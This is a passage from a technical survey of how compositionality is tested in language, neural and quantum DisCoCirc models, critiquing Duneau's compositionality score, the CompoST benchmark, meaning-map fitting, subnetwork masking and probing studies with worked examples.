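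Researchers disagree about whether localism belongs among the aspects. Dhar and colleagues exclude it because they see it as a particular implementation strategy. On a weaker notion of compositionality, a sentence's meaning can depend directly on its whole structure and the meanings of its atoms, without depending on the meanings of the constituents in between. Hupkes and colleagues include the test but call localism highly controversial for natural language, where context often determines what a phrase means.

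The weaker notion excludes very little, though. In the small language, if a model answers "hot" and "cold" differently, any answers to the longer phrases satisfy it, including D's, because no two phrases have the same structure and atoms with the same meanings. Duneau's requirement that g respect the way parts combine already makes the value of a whole depend on the values of its immediate parts. If we drop that requirement, claims of compositionality again become impossible to refute with any answers. Dhar and colleagues have a better case against localism when it is read as a claim about the order in which a model computes things, but behavioural tests can't settle that claim.

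### The factor and the score

Duneau turns the results into numbers by comparing accuracy on the base set, called A, with accuracy on the test set, called B. (The letters have nothing to do with machines A and B.) For a task with two possible answers, the compositionality factor and the compositionality score are

factor = max(0, acc(A) − acc(B))

score = (1 − 2 × factor) × acc(A),

where acc is the share of correct answers according to the true labels. The factor is the drop in accuracy, or 0 if there is no drop. A model that is bad on both sets can have a factor of 0, so the score also takes the base accuracy into account. The drop is doubled because guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A model that is perfect on the base set and guesses on the test set has a factor of 0.5 and therefore a score of 0.

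A model can score higher than another despite being less accurate on both sets. For example, a model with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 has a factor of 0.20 and a score of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. A model with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 has a factor of 0.10 and a score of 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64.

This case isn't unusual. Whenever a model's test accuracy is at least 0.5 and its base accuracy is no lower than its test accuracy, improving the base accuracy alone lowers the score. With a test accuracy of 0.75, the score is 0.75 if the base accuracy is also 0.75, but only 0.50 if the base accuracy is perfect. A model that guesses on both sets also gets 0.50. The score may be useful for detecting a model that has memorised its training data, but choosing between models requires both accuracies.

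The score also depends on the choice of base set, which Duneau acknowledges is arbitrary. Here are the machines' scores on two productivity tests for the small language. In the first, the base set contains phrases with up to three "not"s, and the test set contains phrases with four to ten. In the second, the base set contains phrases with zero or two "not"s, and the test set contains phrases with one or three.

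| Machine | Compositional, with "yes" and "no" as the only values? | Score on the first test | Score on the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes, for B on its 22 phrases | 1 | 1 |
| D | No | 0 | 1 |
| E | Yes | 0.5 | −1 |
| A with its starting values exchanged | Yes | 0 | 0 |

On the second test, E gets the whole base set right and the whole test set wrong, so its factor is 1 and its score is (1 − 2) × 1 = −1, the lowest any model can get. D gets full marks on the same test because none of the phrases has four or more "not"s.

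The score measures how well a model agrees with the labels and how much of that agreement carries over to new combinations, so it doesn't measure compositionality alone. A high score on a well-chosen test is evidence that the model has learned the function the labels follow, but a model that scores low may still be compositional.

### A test without correct labels

The substitution condition can be used to test compositionality on its own. The tester queries the model on many constituents of the same type and finds pairs that get the same answer. The tester then puts both members of a pair into the same context and checks whether the longer phrases also get the same answer. If the visible answers are the model's only values, every pair must pass for the model to be compositional. The test needs no correct labels because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

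Machine D answers "yes" to both "hot" and "not not not not hot". With one more "not" in front of each, it answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so it fails. Machine E passes because it gives two phrases the same answer only when they end in the same word, and putting "not" in front of them doesn't change their last word. Machine A with its starting values swapped also passes, even though all its answers are wrong.

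The number of pairs needed to find a fault depends on where the fault is. Among the 20 phrases with up to nine "not"s, there are 126 pairs in which D gives both phrases the same answer. In 39 of these pairs, D gives the two phrases different answers once a "not" is added to each. This doesn't happen for any pair among the six phrases with up to two "not"s.

Hupkes and colleagues' consistency scores resemble this test because they compare a network's outputs with each other. Their substitutivity test chooses its pairs using the known meanings of the functions, so a model like E would fail it. Their localism test is more similar, because it replaces a constituent with the network's own output for it, even if that output is wrong.

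The test can't be applied to a model that gives every input a different output, because there are no pairs to compare, and a model that always answers "yes" can't fail it. The test also requires the model to give answers for constituents. This is easy in the small language but harder for an English noun such as "thieves" when the task is to judge whether sentences are true. If a model's answers vary at random, the tester has to ask the same question several times to measure how much they vary without any substitution.

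A more basic difficulty is that two constituents can have the same visible answer but different internal meanings. Someone who reads numerals perfectly would fail the test on "5" and "05", which have the same value but different numbers of digits. "Hot" and "hot" with four "not"s have different meanings in the five-meaning map for D, but the readout gives the same answer for both.

A failure therefore shows that the visible answers can't be the model's only values, but not whether the model composes richer ones. It also sets a minimum number of values the model needs, which is more informative than a pass or fail result. D's failure on this pair implies at least three values, one for each of the two phrases and one for phrases that get the answer "no". Testing more contexts would raise the minimum to the full five.

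### When nobody knows the training data

Hupkes et al. and Duneau trained their own models, so they knew which combinations were new to the models. Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text that their developers often keep secret. Dhar et al. note that tests with separate training and test sentences suit such models poorly, because the models were not trained from scratch on the tester's sentences and their training text may well have included similar ones.

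*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) therefore tests systematicity instead of productivity, which it defines as understanding complex expressions that one has never encountered. A productivity test needs expressions that are new to the model, but even when the training data are public, one can hardly check them for anything beyond exact copies of an expression. The systematicity test doesn't require new expressions. If a model understands some complex expressions, it should also understand any other expression built from the same constituents with the same rules. The tester needs to know only whether the model can handle the smaller expressions.

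The task in CompoST is to translate English questions into queries for DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. For example, one question asks for the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson and parent of Malia Obama. It combines three facts, which two smaller questions cover together. One asks for the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson, and the other asks for the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama. The largest questions combine nine facts in the main pattern. For each large question, Schmidt and colleagues also generated every smaller question that corresponds to a connected part of it.

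Schmidt and colleagues made three datasets with 2,803 questions each. In the easy dataset, the training questions contain up to 75% of the facts in the large question they come from. The limit is 50% in the medium dataset and 25% in the hard one, but it is never lower than two facts, so that the training questions include examples of how to combine facts. They sorted the remaining questions by size and kept the half with the larger questions for the final test.

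They tried five language models from 2024 in more than 400 experiments. A query's score is its F1, which is 1 if it returns exactly the right results and lower if it returns wrong ones or misses some. Without further training, the best models averaged at most 0.09 on the larger new questions. Most of the errors at this stage may have little to do with compositionality, since a model also has to know what DBpedia calls each relation. Further training on the smaller questions, known as fine-tuning, should remove that obstacle. The best model after fine-tuning was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

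| Dataset | Training questions | Smaller new questions | Larger new questions | Larger new questions, best result with solved parts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The first three columns show that the fine-tuned model does well on the questions it trained on and worse as the questions get larger. The last column comes from a variant in which the prompt contains up to ten smaller questions with their correct queries, which together include every fact in the large question. This variant is the most informative, because what the models were trained on hardly matters when the prompt contains all the parts. The best scores, from GPT-4o-mini on the medium dataset and Meta's Llama 3.3 on the other two, were still only a little over half.

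Schmidt and colleagues calculate a second score that depends on whether a model can answer the smaller questions contained in a large one. A correct answer to the large question counts in the model's favour only if the model also answers every smaller question correctly. Otherwise it counts as a false positive, since the model may have used a shortcut. A wrong answer counts against the model if it answered smaller questions that cover all the facts, and is otherwise left out. The fine-tuned model scored 0.31, 0.22 and 0.10 on the larger new questions in the three datasets. With the solved parts in the prompt, no model scored above 0.57.

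This improves on accuracy alone because it separates not knowing the parts from failing to combine them, but it still relies on correct labels. A model that consistently treated "and" as "or" could answer all the questions about single facts and get most of the combined ones wrong. It would score badly for the same reason as E, despite being compositional.

Schmidt and colleagues say that success on their benchmark wouldn't prove that a model reasons compositionally, but that failure in such a controlled setting strongly suggests that it doesn't generalise compositionally. The second claim seems a little too strong, because the larger questions need longer queries, in which one slip can spoil the result, and there is no comparison like Hupkes and colleagues' to show how much of the drop is due to length.

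The larger questions can also be ambiguous. In the question about Malia Obama's parent, "and" can join "spouse" and "parent", as in the official query, or "child" and "parent", in which case the question is about the spouse of Malia's mother. Both readings lead to Barack Obama, but with other people they could lead to different answers. A model that chose the second reading would then get a low score for a compositional interpretation.

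## Test results for models built from grammatical parts

The models in Duneau's experiments have a separate part for each word, as machine A has for "not", but they learn from examples what each part should do. Duneau built them with DisCoCirc, Bob Coecke's framework for turning a text into a diagram of boxes and wires.

### Boxes and wires

In the story "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", Alice, the park and the milk each get a wire that carries the model's current state for that person, place or object. Verbs are boxes that change these states. The "moved to" box acts on the wires for Alice and the park, and the "grabbed" box then acts on the wires for Alice and the milk. Grammar determines which wires enter which box. Both mentions of Alice share one wire because they refer to the same person.

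"Moved" and "to" are separate. "To" is a box with a hole, which "moved" fills. To run a model, Duneau replaces "to" with two ordinary boxes, one before "moved" and one after it.

A word has the same box wherever it occurs, and training adjusts only the insides of the boxes. Duneau wired the boxes by hand, following a parser's output. This wiring is the parse map e, and the trained boxes make up the meaning map g. The model applies e and then g, so it is syntactically compositional by construction. For the same reason, Duneau doesn't test localism.

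The wiring alone prevents some mistakes. If Alice moved to the park and Bill moved to the kitchen, the two boxes share no wires, so the diagram and the answer are the same whichever sentence comes first. But the wiring doesn't determine what "moved" does to Alice's state. A model could learn a box for "moved" that does nothing, just as machine E skips "not".

### The stories and the models

The stories extend task 6 of bAbI, a collection of simple reading tests. They involve eight people, eight places and four objects. In one story, Clara goes to the bathroom, Bill travels to the kitchen and picks up the football, and Clara moves back to the office. The question is "Is Bill in the kitchen?" The answer depends only on the last place Bill went, so a model should ignore Clara and the football.

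To answer, the model builds diagrams for two statements, "Bill is in the kitchen" and "Bill is not in the kitchen". It compares each with the states the story left on the wires for Bill and the kitchen, and chooses the statement with the greater overlap. It discards the other wires.

Duneau compared two kinds of model with this wiring. In the quantum models, each wire carries one qubit, the basic unit of memory in a quantum computer, and each box is a small quantum circuit with adjustable settings. The joint state of several qubits can contain correlations that their separate states don't, so describing n qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers. Duneau calculated the circuits' outputs exactly on an ordinary server rather than running them on a quantum computer.

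In the neural models, each wire carries a list of between 2 and 50 numbers, and each box is a small neural network. The models join the lists end to end, so twice as many nouns need twice as many numbers. The boxes in the linear version compute only weighted sums. Those in the non-linear version also apply a fixed non-linear function to the sums, so they can compute a wider range of functions.

There were four datasets, one for each remaining aspect of compositionality:

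| Dataset | Stories in the test set |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Stories with more sentences than those in training |
| Systematicity | Stories with new pairings of people and places |
| Substitutivity | Stories with more synonyms, such as "journeyed" for "went" |
| Overgeneralisation | Training stories to which Duneau had given wrong labels |

Training produces a new version of a model after each pass through the data, and the experimenter has to choose one to test. For the first three datasets, Duneau chose the version with the best estimated compositionality score on a separate validation set, which included some stories of the harder kind used in the test. The models never trained on these harder stories, but using them to choose a version may have slightly inflated the results.

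### The scores

On productivity and substitutivity, the models got about 90% to 97% of the training stories right and 70% to 80% of the test stories. The compositionality scores came out as follows:

| Test | Quantum models | Neural models |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |

For example, accuracies of 0.92 and 0.70 give a score of 0.52, while 0.93 and 0.78 give 0.65. The productivity scores are close to the 0.5 that guessing would give, even though the models answered correctly on most of the longer stories.

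All the models had similar test accuracy on productivity, so their scores differed mainly because their training accuracy did. Duneau also trained a quantum model with curriculum learning, starting with short stories and gradually adding longer ones. This produced the largest gap between training and test accuracy.

The substitutivity results are hard to separate from productivity. Accuracy fell as the number of synonyms rose, but stories with more synonyms also tend to have more sentences, and Duneau suspects that length contributed to the drop, especially for the quantum models.

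The two kinds of model differed most clearly on systematicity. The non-linear neural model fitted its training stories but did no better than guessing on new pairings, while the quantum models' accuracy stayed fairly steady across the test stories.

Crediting quantum circuits for this would be premature, because the neural models were sensitive to their settings and Duneau lacked the time and computing resources to tune them all fully. For systematicity, the linear model reused settings from another task, and an automatic search for the non-linear model chose only two numbers per wire. The scores also come from the best model of each kind, and Duneau measured how much results vary for productivity but not for the other tests.

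Scores varied considerably when Duneau divided the productivity data in five different ways and trained each kind of model on every division. The ordinary quantum model's scores varied the most. With curriculum learning they were more consistent, but they stayed below 0.6. The two neural versions did about equally well, although the linear one fitted its training stories more closely than new stories of the same lengths.

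Some of the variation came from the choice of version, because the validation sets were small and the estimated scores were noisy. In three of the five divisions, a high compositionality score came with lower test accuracy.

### Training on wrong answers

According to Duneau's main text, the quantum model still followed the general rule with up to 30% of the training labels wrong, and began to memorise substantially at 40%. But the appendix lists datasets with 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% wrong labels and none with 40%, so it is unclear exactly where the change occurred.

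Even when few labels were wrong, the quantum model's accuracy on new stories fell slightly as the number of wrong labels increased, which suggests that it had learned some of them.

The neural model showed no clear trend. It lost accuracy on new stories at every level, and lost about as much when all its training labels were right as when half were wrong. Duneau takes this as a sign that the model was memorising correct examples too. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because Duneau tested only one model of each kind and limited the quantum model to 30 passes through the data, compared with 50 in the neural model's settings.

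### Opening up a trained model

Duneau then examined the quantum model trained on productivity, again mainly by measuring overlap, which is 1 for two identical states and 0 for two states that a measurement can distinguish perfectly. A box can also be converted into a state, so words can be compared in the same way.

The eight people had nearly identical starting states, and so did the eight places. This does no harm because each person and place has its own wire. The four movement verbs, which should be synonyms, formed two groups with almost no overlap. The verbs in the larger group left a person's state nearly unchanged, so "to" must make most of the change when those verbs are used. The verbs for picking up and dropping objects looked unrelated when Duneau compared them directly. But the verbs for picking up were very similar in their effect on the two possible answers, while those for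 dropping varied more.

Next, Duneau tested the model on small fragments of stories. When given Andrew and the park but no sentences, the model favoured "Andrew is not in the park" almost as strongly as it could. No training story includes a person who does nothing. After "Andrew moved to the park", the model favoured the opposite statement just as strongly.

The remaining checks compared pairs of fragments. For each pair, Duneau attached one of the two statements about Andrew and the park, discarded the other wires and calculated the overlap between the results. The overlap should be low for fragments that need different treatment and high for fragments that differ only in irrelevant ways.

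| First fragment | Second fragment | Overlap wanted | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew goes to the park | Nothing happens | Low | Very small |
| Andrew goes to the park | Andrew goes to the kitchen | Low | Close to 0 |
| Andrew goes to the park | Clara goes to the park | Low | 0 with "is not in", large with "is in" |
| Andrew goes to the park, then the kitchen | Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park | Low | Fairly high |
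| Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park | Andrew goes to the park | High | About 0.5 |
| Clara goes to the park, then Andrew does | Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does | High | Low |
| Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does | Andrew goes to the park | High | About 0.5 |

The model therefore distinguished places well but had trouble with people and the order of events. It also retained outdated information. Once Andrew is in the park, his earlier visit to the kitchen shouldn't matter, but it still changed the state considerably.

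Duneau finds this unsurprising because the boxes are unitary and therefore reversible. A reversible box never turns two different states into the same state. If the visit to the kitchen left a trace, going to the park couldn't erase it, although the trace might not affect the final comparison with the two statements.

Duneau concluded from these checks that the model had learned to answer a question closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than to "Is Andrew in the park?" The two questions have the same answer in many short stories, but different answers when Clara goes to the park and Andrew goes to the kitchen.

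Duneau tested this explanation by sorting the stories by how many sentences mentioned the place in the question. When another person was at that place, the model tended to answer incorrectly, most often with a false "yes". Longer stories contain more sentences that mention the place, which explains why accuracy fell with length. The same explanation may account for the poor result of curriculum learning, since a model that starts with short stories has even less need to distinguish the two questions.

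"Is somebody in the park?" only approximates the question the model learned. If it had learned exactly that question, it wouldn't need to distinguish Clara arriving before Andrew from Clara arriving after him, but the overlap for that pair was low. The overlaps measure how much a change in the story affects the state, but Duneau didn't check whether the effect favoured the right answer, so the sorted accuracies are stronger evidence.

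### Compositional with the wrong values

This model is compositional in both of Duneau's senses. It computes meanings with a map that follows the grammar, and its last step only picks the larger of two overlaps, so the composition determines the answer. It still does badly on productivity because its boxes have the wrong values. Machine E has the same problem.

The model's main fault was that it had learned the wrong rule, which it also applied to longer stories. The drop in accuracy on those stories isn't enough to identify this fault, because memorising the training data or failing to follow the grammar could also cause a drop. The model follows the grammar by construction, so the second explanation is false.

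The model's structure helped Duneau find the fault. Because each word has its own box, Duneau could run the boxes for Andrew and the park without a story, or replace Andrew with Clara and change nothing else. The boxes made it easier to guess how to sort the model's mistakes so that the pattern showed. But confirming the explanation required only the model's answers, so a tester without access to the boxes could have found the same pattern by sorting the mistakes that way.

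These results all come from one author's experiments with very small models and computer-generated stories with a vocabulary of a few dozen words. Duneau is affiliated with the University of Oxford and Quantinuum, a company that builds quantum computers. The paper is also inconsistent about the quantum models' learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training. The text gives 0.0005 but the table beside it gives 0.005, a discrepancy that matters to anyone repeating the work.

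The experiments include no standard network without grammatical wiring, so they can show how the wiring behaves with different kinds of boxes, but not whether it improves on such a network.

### The earlier study on a quantum computer

An earlier study did include standard models. *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024) tested quantum DisCoCirc models on stories about people who walk, turn, follow each other or go in opposite directions. The task was to determine whether two of the people end up going the same way. In one version, people could face only north or south, and in the other, any of the four compass directions.

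Duneau and colleagues trained the models in simulation on stories with up to eight people. The two-direction model got every simulated story right, including stories with up to 20 people. For larger stories, they used H1-1, a trapped-ion quantum computer made by Quantinuum. It has only 20 qubits, but reusing qubits partway through a calculation let them run some stories with up to 30 people. Accuracy didn't fall significantly.

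Inspecting the model's internals reveals a weakness that these tests missed. "Turns around" should rotate a qubit by exactly half a turn, but the trained box was slightly off. After 30 turns in a row, the errors added up to an extra half turn, so turning around 30 times had about the same effect as turning around once. In the small language, this would be like treating 30 "not"s as one. The box for "follows" corrects the errors only if it comes after no more than about 15 consecutive turns. Like machine D, the model can be right on every tested input and still fail on longer inputs of a particular kind.

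The four-direction model is a more serious case. Its single qubit per person was too small to store four directions cleanly, so it merged north with west and south with east, and effectively worked with two directions. This lowered its accuracy only slightly, because few stories ended with the two people at right angles. The model stayed above 80% on stories with up to 20 people and so appeared to generalise well. Its accuracy dropped when Duneau and colleagues added a left or right turn to the end of the stories, and rose to 100% when they added "follows" or "goes in the opposite direction of".

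The 2025 model failed on longer stories because they exposed its wrong values more often. The four-direction model stayed accurate because the longer stories had the same bias as the training stories and seldom exposed the fault.

For comparison, Duneau and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in April 2024. All three performed close to chance on larger stories. The researchers report that none of them generalised compositionally, but caution that no fair direct comparison with the quantum models is possible. The quantum models treated every name as "person" and had some facts built in, such as that a right turn undoes a left turn. The standard networks had to learn 30 names, about 60% of their vocabulary, from fewer than 900 training stories.

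The trained networks also got only about 66% to 73% of their training stories right. Testing for compositional generalisation requires a model that gets the base set right, so the test hardly applies to these two networks. GPT-4 was near 50% even on the small stories. These results show that the models couldn't do the task under those conditions, but they are little evidence about whether the models could have extended a rule they had learned.

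*Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as establishing that quantum compositional models have "a measurable advantage" on such tasks. This claim is too strong given the study's own warning and Duneau's later results, in which neural models with the same wiring did about as well as quantum ones on productivity and substitutivity. *Mu-DisCoCat* (2026) uses DisCoCat, the predecessor of DisCoCirc, for a different task, matching images with captions that combine familiar concepts in new ways, and reports that this is feasible on current quantum processors.

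## Looking for the composing steps inside trained networks

Duneau's models have a separate box for each word, but an ordinary transformer processes every word with the same weights. A researcher who suspects that the transformer composes meanings must therefore first find where it does so. One approach is to write down a meaning map and check how closely it reproduces the network's internal signals. Another is to look for a group of weights that carries out one step, and remove it. A third is to change a value partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes as a meaning map predicts.

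### Fitting a meaning map

A network usually represents a sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To fit a meaning map to these embeddings, a researcher chooses a grammar and builds a small model with adjustable parts for the grammar's atoms and rules. The small model follows each sentence's parse tree, and training adjusts the parts to bring the result as close as possible to the network's embedding. The error on new sentences measures how well the fitted map describes the network.

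Thomas McCoy and colleagues tried this in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), using recurrent networks that had learned to copy sequences of digits. In the simplest version, the small model has one list of numbers for each digit and one for each position. It multiplies every number in a digit's list by every number in its position's list, an operation written ⊗, and adds up the results. Its approximation of the sequence 7, 2 is therefore

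(7 ⊗ first) + (2 ⊗ second).

McCoy and colleagues then gave such approximations to the half of the network that writes the output, which could still produce the correct digits. The approximations therefore preserved the information that the network uses. The results were less encouraging for four models of real sentences, where a description that ignored word order did almost as well as descriptions that included sentence structure.

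In the same year, Jacob Andreas proposed a more general measure, the tree reconstruction error, in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. The tester chooses how parts combine, for example by adding their lists of numbers, then searches for values for the smallest parts that bring the combined results closest to the network's representations. The error is the distance that remains. Andreas pointed out that the tester has to restrict the combining operation beforehand, because an unrestricted one could look up the right representation for each tree, which would make the error zero for any network. The readout that takes whole parse trees as its input has the same loophole.

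*Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Pandey, 2023) applied the idea to transformers. The small model has a module for each grammar rule, such as the rule that joins a noun phrase and a verb phrase into a sentence. A module takes in one list of numbers for each constituent, 768 numbers long in the basic design, and outputs one list for the whole. Pandey trained the modules together on 1,250 parse trees and tested them on another 244. The trees used 273 rules, all of which appear in the training set.

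The modules came in three versions. The linear version computes only weighted sums. The second replaces any negative results with zero, and the third ("double") adds another round of weighted sums after that. Pandey divided each error by the average squared distance between the embeddings of different sentences. The lowest errors on the test trees were as follows:

| Transformer | Linear modules | Double modules |
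|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.765 | 0.625 |
| MPNet-base | 0.606 | 0.538 |
| GTR-T5-base | 0.541 | 0.499 |
| GTR-T5-large | 0.550 | 0.502 |
| GTR-T5-xl | 0.536 | 0.498 |

The second version did much worse, with errors between 0.775 and 4.17, probably because its modules can't output the negative numbers that embeddings contain.

Pandey interprets these figures as the share of the variation in the embeddings that the modules fail to explain. On that reading, the modules explain about half of the variation for the GTR-T5 models, whatever their size. Pandey also infers from the small gap between the columns that much of the composition is linear. He suggests that transformers need their non-linear steps mainly for phrases such as "village on the river", where "on" doesn't mean "on top of".

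But the figures don't seem to support this. Let X and Y be the embeddings of two sentences chosen at random, and μ the average embedding. Then the average squared distances satisfy

E|X − Y|² = 2 E|X − μ|².

A model that always outputs μ therefore has an error of 0.5 on this scale, assuming the division was by the average over pairs of sentences, as the description suggests. None of the fitted models does noticeably better, so the table is hardly evidence that composition along the parse tree describes these embeddings.

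This failure doesn't show that the transformers aren't compositional either. The modules had about a million weights each, far too many to determine from 1,250 examples, and limited computing power forced Pandey to use one learning rate throughout. Pandey also notes that the grammar, taken from a standard collection of parsed English, may differ from the structure a transformer uses. A bad fit is therefore evidence only against the combination of grammar, kind of module and training procedure that was tested.

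A separate test of a single rule gave a clearer result. Pandey trained a linear module only on determiners followed by nouns, such as "the tree", and then tested it on other pairs. Its error was larger for quantifiers such as "several" and larger still for adjectives. Linguists would expect this order, since quantifiers behave partly like determiners and partly like adjectives.

Even a perfect fit would not show how a network reaches its embeddings. For example, after machine C reads a phrase, its memory contains the number of "not"s and the last word. A map g can assign (0, hot) to "hot" and (0, cold) to "cold", and add 1 to the count for each "not". This g follows A's grammar and reproduces C's final memory exactly for every phrase. But on "not not hot", C counts to 2 before it stores "hot", so its memory never contains (1, hot), the value g assigns to "not hot". C reaches the same final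 memory without following g's steps. Such a fit establishes syntactic compositionality on the reading that asks for an explicit g, but not on the reading that concerns how the model works.

### Removing one subroutine

The second method is to look for the composing steps themselves. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick trained networks to pick which of four images breaks a rule that the other three follow, for example that one shape is inside another and touches it. A network could check the two conditions separately or match the images to a stored template that combines them.

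To find out which it does, Lepori and colleagues freeze the trained weights and learn a mask that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero. They train the mask on a task that depends on only one condition, such as whether one shape is inside the other, and add a penalty that favors keeping fewer weights. The weights that remain are the candidate subnetwork for "inside".

They then use two test sets. The odd image fails only the "inside" condition in the first and only the "contact" condition in the second. If the network checks the conditions separately, the subnetwork should do better on the first set, and the network without it should do better on the second. If the network has only learned the combination, neither should do better on one set than on the other.

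Lepori and colleagues tested two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on three pairs of conditions. They also tested BERT-Small, a small language model, on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject or a pronoun with the noun it refers to. This gave 16 combinations of network, task and condition. Almost all the networks they analysed solved the full task more than 99% of the time. The subnetworks did significantly better on their own condition in all 16 combinations. When they removed the subnetwork, the difference between the two test sets was significant in only 8.

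The second number matters more, because a mask can create an ability that the network didn't have. BERT-Small has almost 13 million weights that the mask can keep or drop, and choosing among so many is itself a form of training. Lepori and colleagues checked this by learning masks for untrained networks with random weights. They could still find subnetworks that handled one condition and not the other. But removing these subnetworks from a random ResNet50 brought every score down to chance, and removing them from a random BERT-Small often produced the opposite of the expected pattern. The results for the trained BERT-Small differed significantly from those for random networks, but only three of the six results for the trained ResNet50 did.

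The comparison may still favour the trained networks somewhat. For each trained network and condition, Lepori and colleagues searched through mask settings and kept those that gave the clearest separation on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks without a new search.

Pretraining on ordinary text made the separation in BERT-Small more reliable, but pretraining on images did not do the same for ResNet50.

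The method can suggest that a machine composes when it only looks up answers, as machine B shows. If we remove the 20 rows of B's table for phrases that contain "not", B still answers "hot" and "cold" correctly but can't answer any of the negated phrases. The 20 rows by themselves answer the negated phrases but neither of the bare words. We would expect the same results if B had a separate component for negation, but B answers each phrase from a single row and reuses nothing. To detect composition, one also has to check that the network uses the same subnetwork for many different inputs.

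In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues made such a check and, according to Lepori and colleagues, found different subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both. On SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump twice", the subnetwork for one part of the data often failed on other parts, and the team concluded that networks don't combine subroutines flexibly. But they had not looked for a subnetwork for a single operation such as "twice".

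The conditions in the odd-one-out task also combine in a particularly simple way, because "inside" and "contact" can be checked independently. In "not not hot", by contrast, the outer "not" has to act on the value of "not hot". Having a separate part for each condition is a weaker form of structure than this nesting. A researcher must also name the conditions before looking for them.

### A subnetwork that generalises better

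In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used masks to look for a hidden ability to handle new constructions. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to turn English into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases modified an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or a subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

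They then trained a mask for each new construction, using part of the sentences with that construction, and tested the resulting subnetwork on the rest. These are the average shares of exactly correct outputs:

| Task | New position of the phrase | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
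| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

On new sentences of the familiar kind, the whole networks got almost everything right and the subnetworks at least 94%.

The subnetworks had an advantage over the whole networks because their masks were trained with correct answers for the new construction. The random networks of Lepori and colleagues show that this is a serious concern. But a mask evidently can't create every ability in these transformers, since the subnetwork for subjects got only 12.4% of the logical formulas right. It seems likely that the mask for indirect objects isolated something that the original training had at least partly put there.

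Kumon and Yanaka removed information about syntax from the networks' activations. They used a method called LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting the removed information better than a constant guess would. They applied it to one layer after another. In some runs they removed all information about where phrases begin and end, or about which word depends on which. In others they removed only the information about phrases that modify an indirect object.

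Removing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the indirect-object subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero in both tasks. Removing all information about dependencies had the same effect on logical formulas, but not on translation. So the subnetwork relies on syntax. But when Kumon and Yanaka removed only the information about modified indirect objects, accuracy fell much less. They argue that a compositional solution would have failed completely without this information, and conclude that the subnetwork also uses a non-compositional one.

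This conclusion depends on what a compositional solution has to represent. A model that treats "the girl in the room" the same way in every position might have one signal for modified noun phrases and another for indirect objects, with no separate signal for the combination. Removing the combination might then do only limited damage, even though the model composes perfectly. The experiment does show that the subnetwork doesn't depend entirely on the information Kumon and Yanaka expected it to need.

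By contrast, removing the information about modified subjects hurt the subnetwork for subjects almost as much as removing all phrase boundaries, so it seems to use this syntax when it gets an answer right. But it did considerably better without the information about modified direct objects, especially at logical formulas, apparently because the network had tied such phrases too closely to the one position in which it had seen them.

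Kumon and Yanaka also followed the translation networks through 500 passes over the training data. After pass 200, the intact indirect-object subnetwork kept getting more accurate, but its accuracy with syntactic information removed hardly changed. They infer that the network learned its non-syntactic solution early and added a syntactic one gradually. In another experiment, they added training sentences in which a relative clause modified an indirect object. The whole network's accuracy on the new construction improved by about 40%. Removing the relevant syntactic information eliminated almost all of this gain, so the added sentences changed how the network solved the task as well as how often it succeeded.

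### Values that one can read but the network may not use

If a network composes meanings step by step, it should compute the value of an inner constituent before it computes the answer. Researchers often look for such values with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations.

Dhar and colleagues compared probes with ordinary test questions on 12 LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 language models from 2023 and 2024. One task asks whether "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record". Another asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, as it does from "red car" to "red vehicle" but not from "small elephant" to "small animal". The third tests whether the model judges a trenchcoat to be closer to a coat than a turncoat is.

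On the first task, the models' answers scored from 12.6 to 78.5 out of 100, and further training to follow instructions lowered the smaller LLaMA-2 model's score from 78.0 to 18.0. Larger models weren't reliably better. Scores lay between 33 and 43 on the second task and ranged from 45% to 96% on the third. The probes did better than chance across models and layers, usually best in the middle layers on the first two tasks. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't consistently turn it into correct answers.

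Some of the low scores can be explained more simply by models giving the same answer to every question. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on the second task, which is the score for always giving the same answer under that task's scoring method when "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Three models have identical scores of 78.49 on the first task, which suggests that they too may have given only one answer. Such a model could represent every phrase well, but its answers would not show this because of how it responds to the prompt.

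The probes also had an advantage, because the second task comes with about 60,000 labelled training examples. A probe could learn from these that "red" carries over and "small" doesn't. It would then need only to identify the adjective, not the meaning of the whole phrase. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish whether the models use the information the probes find.

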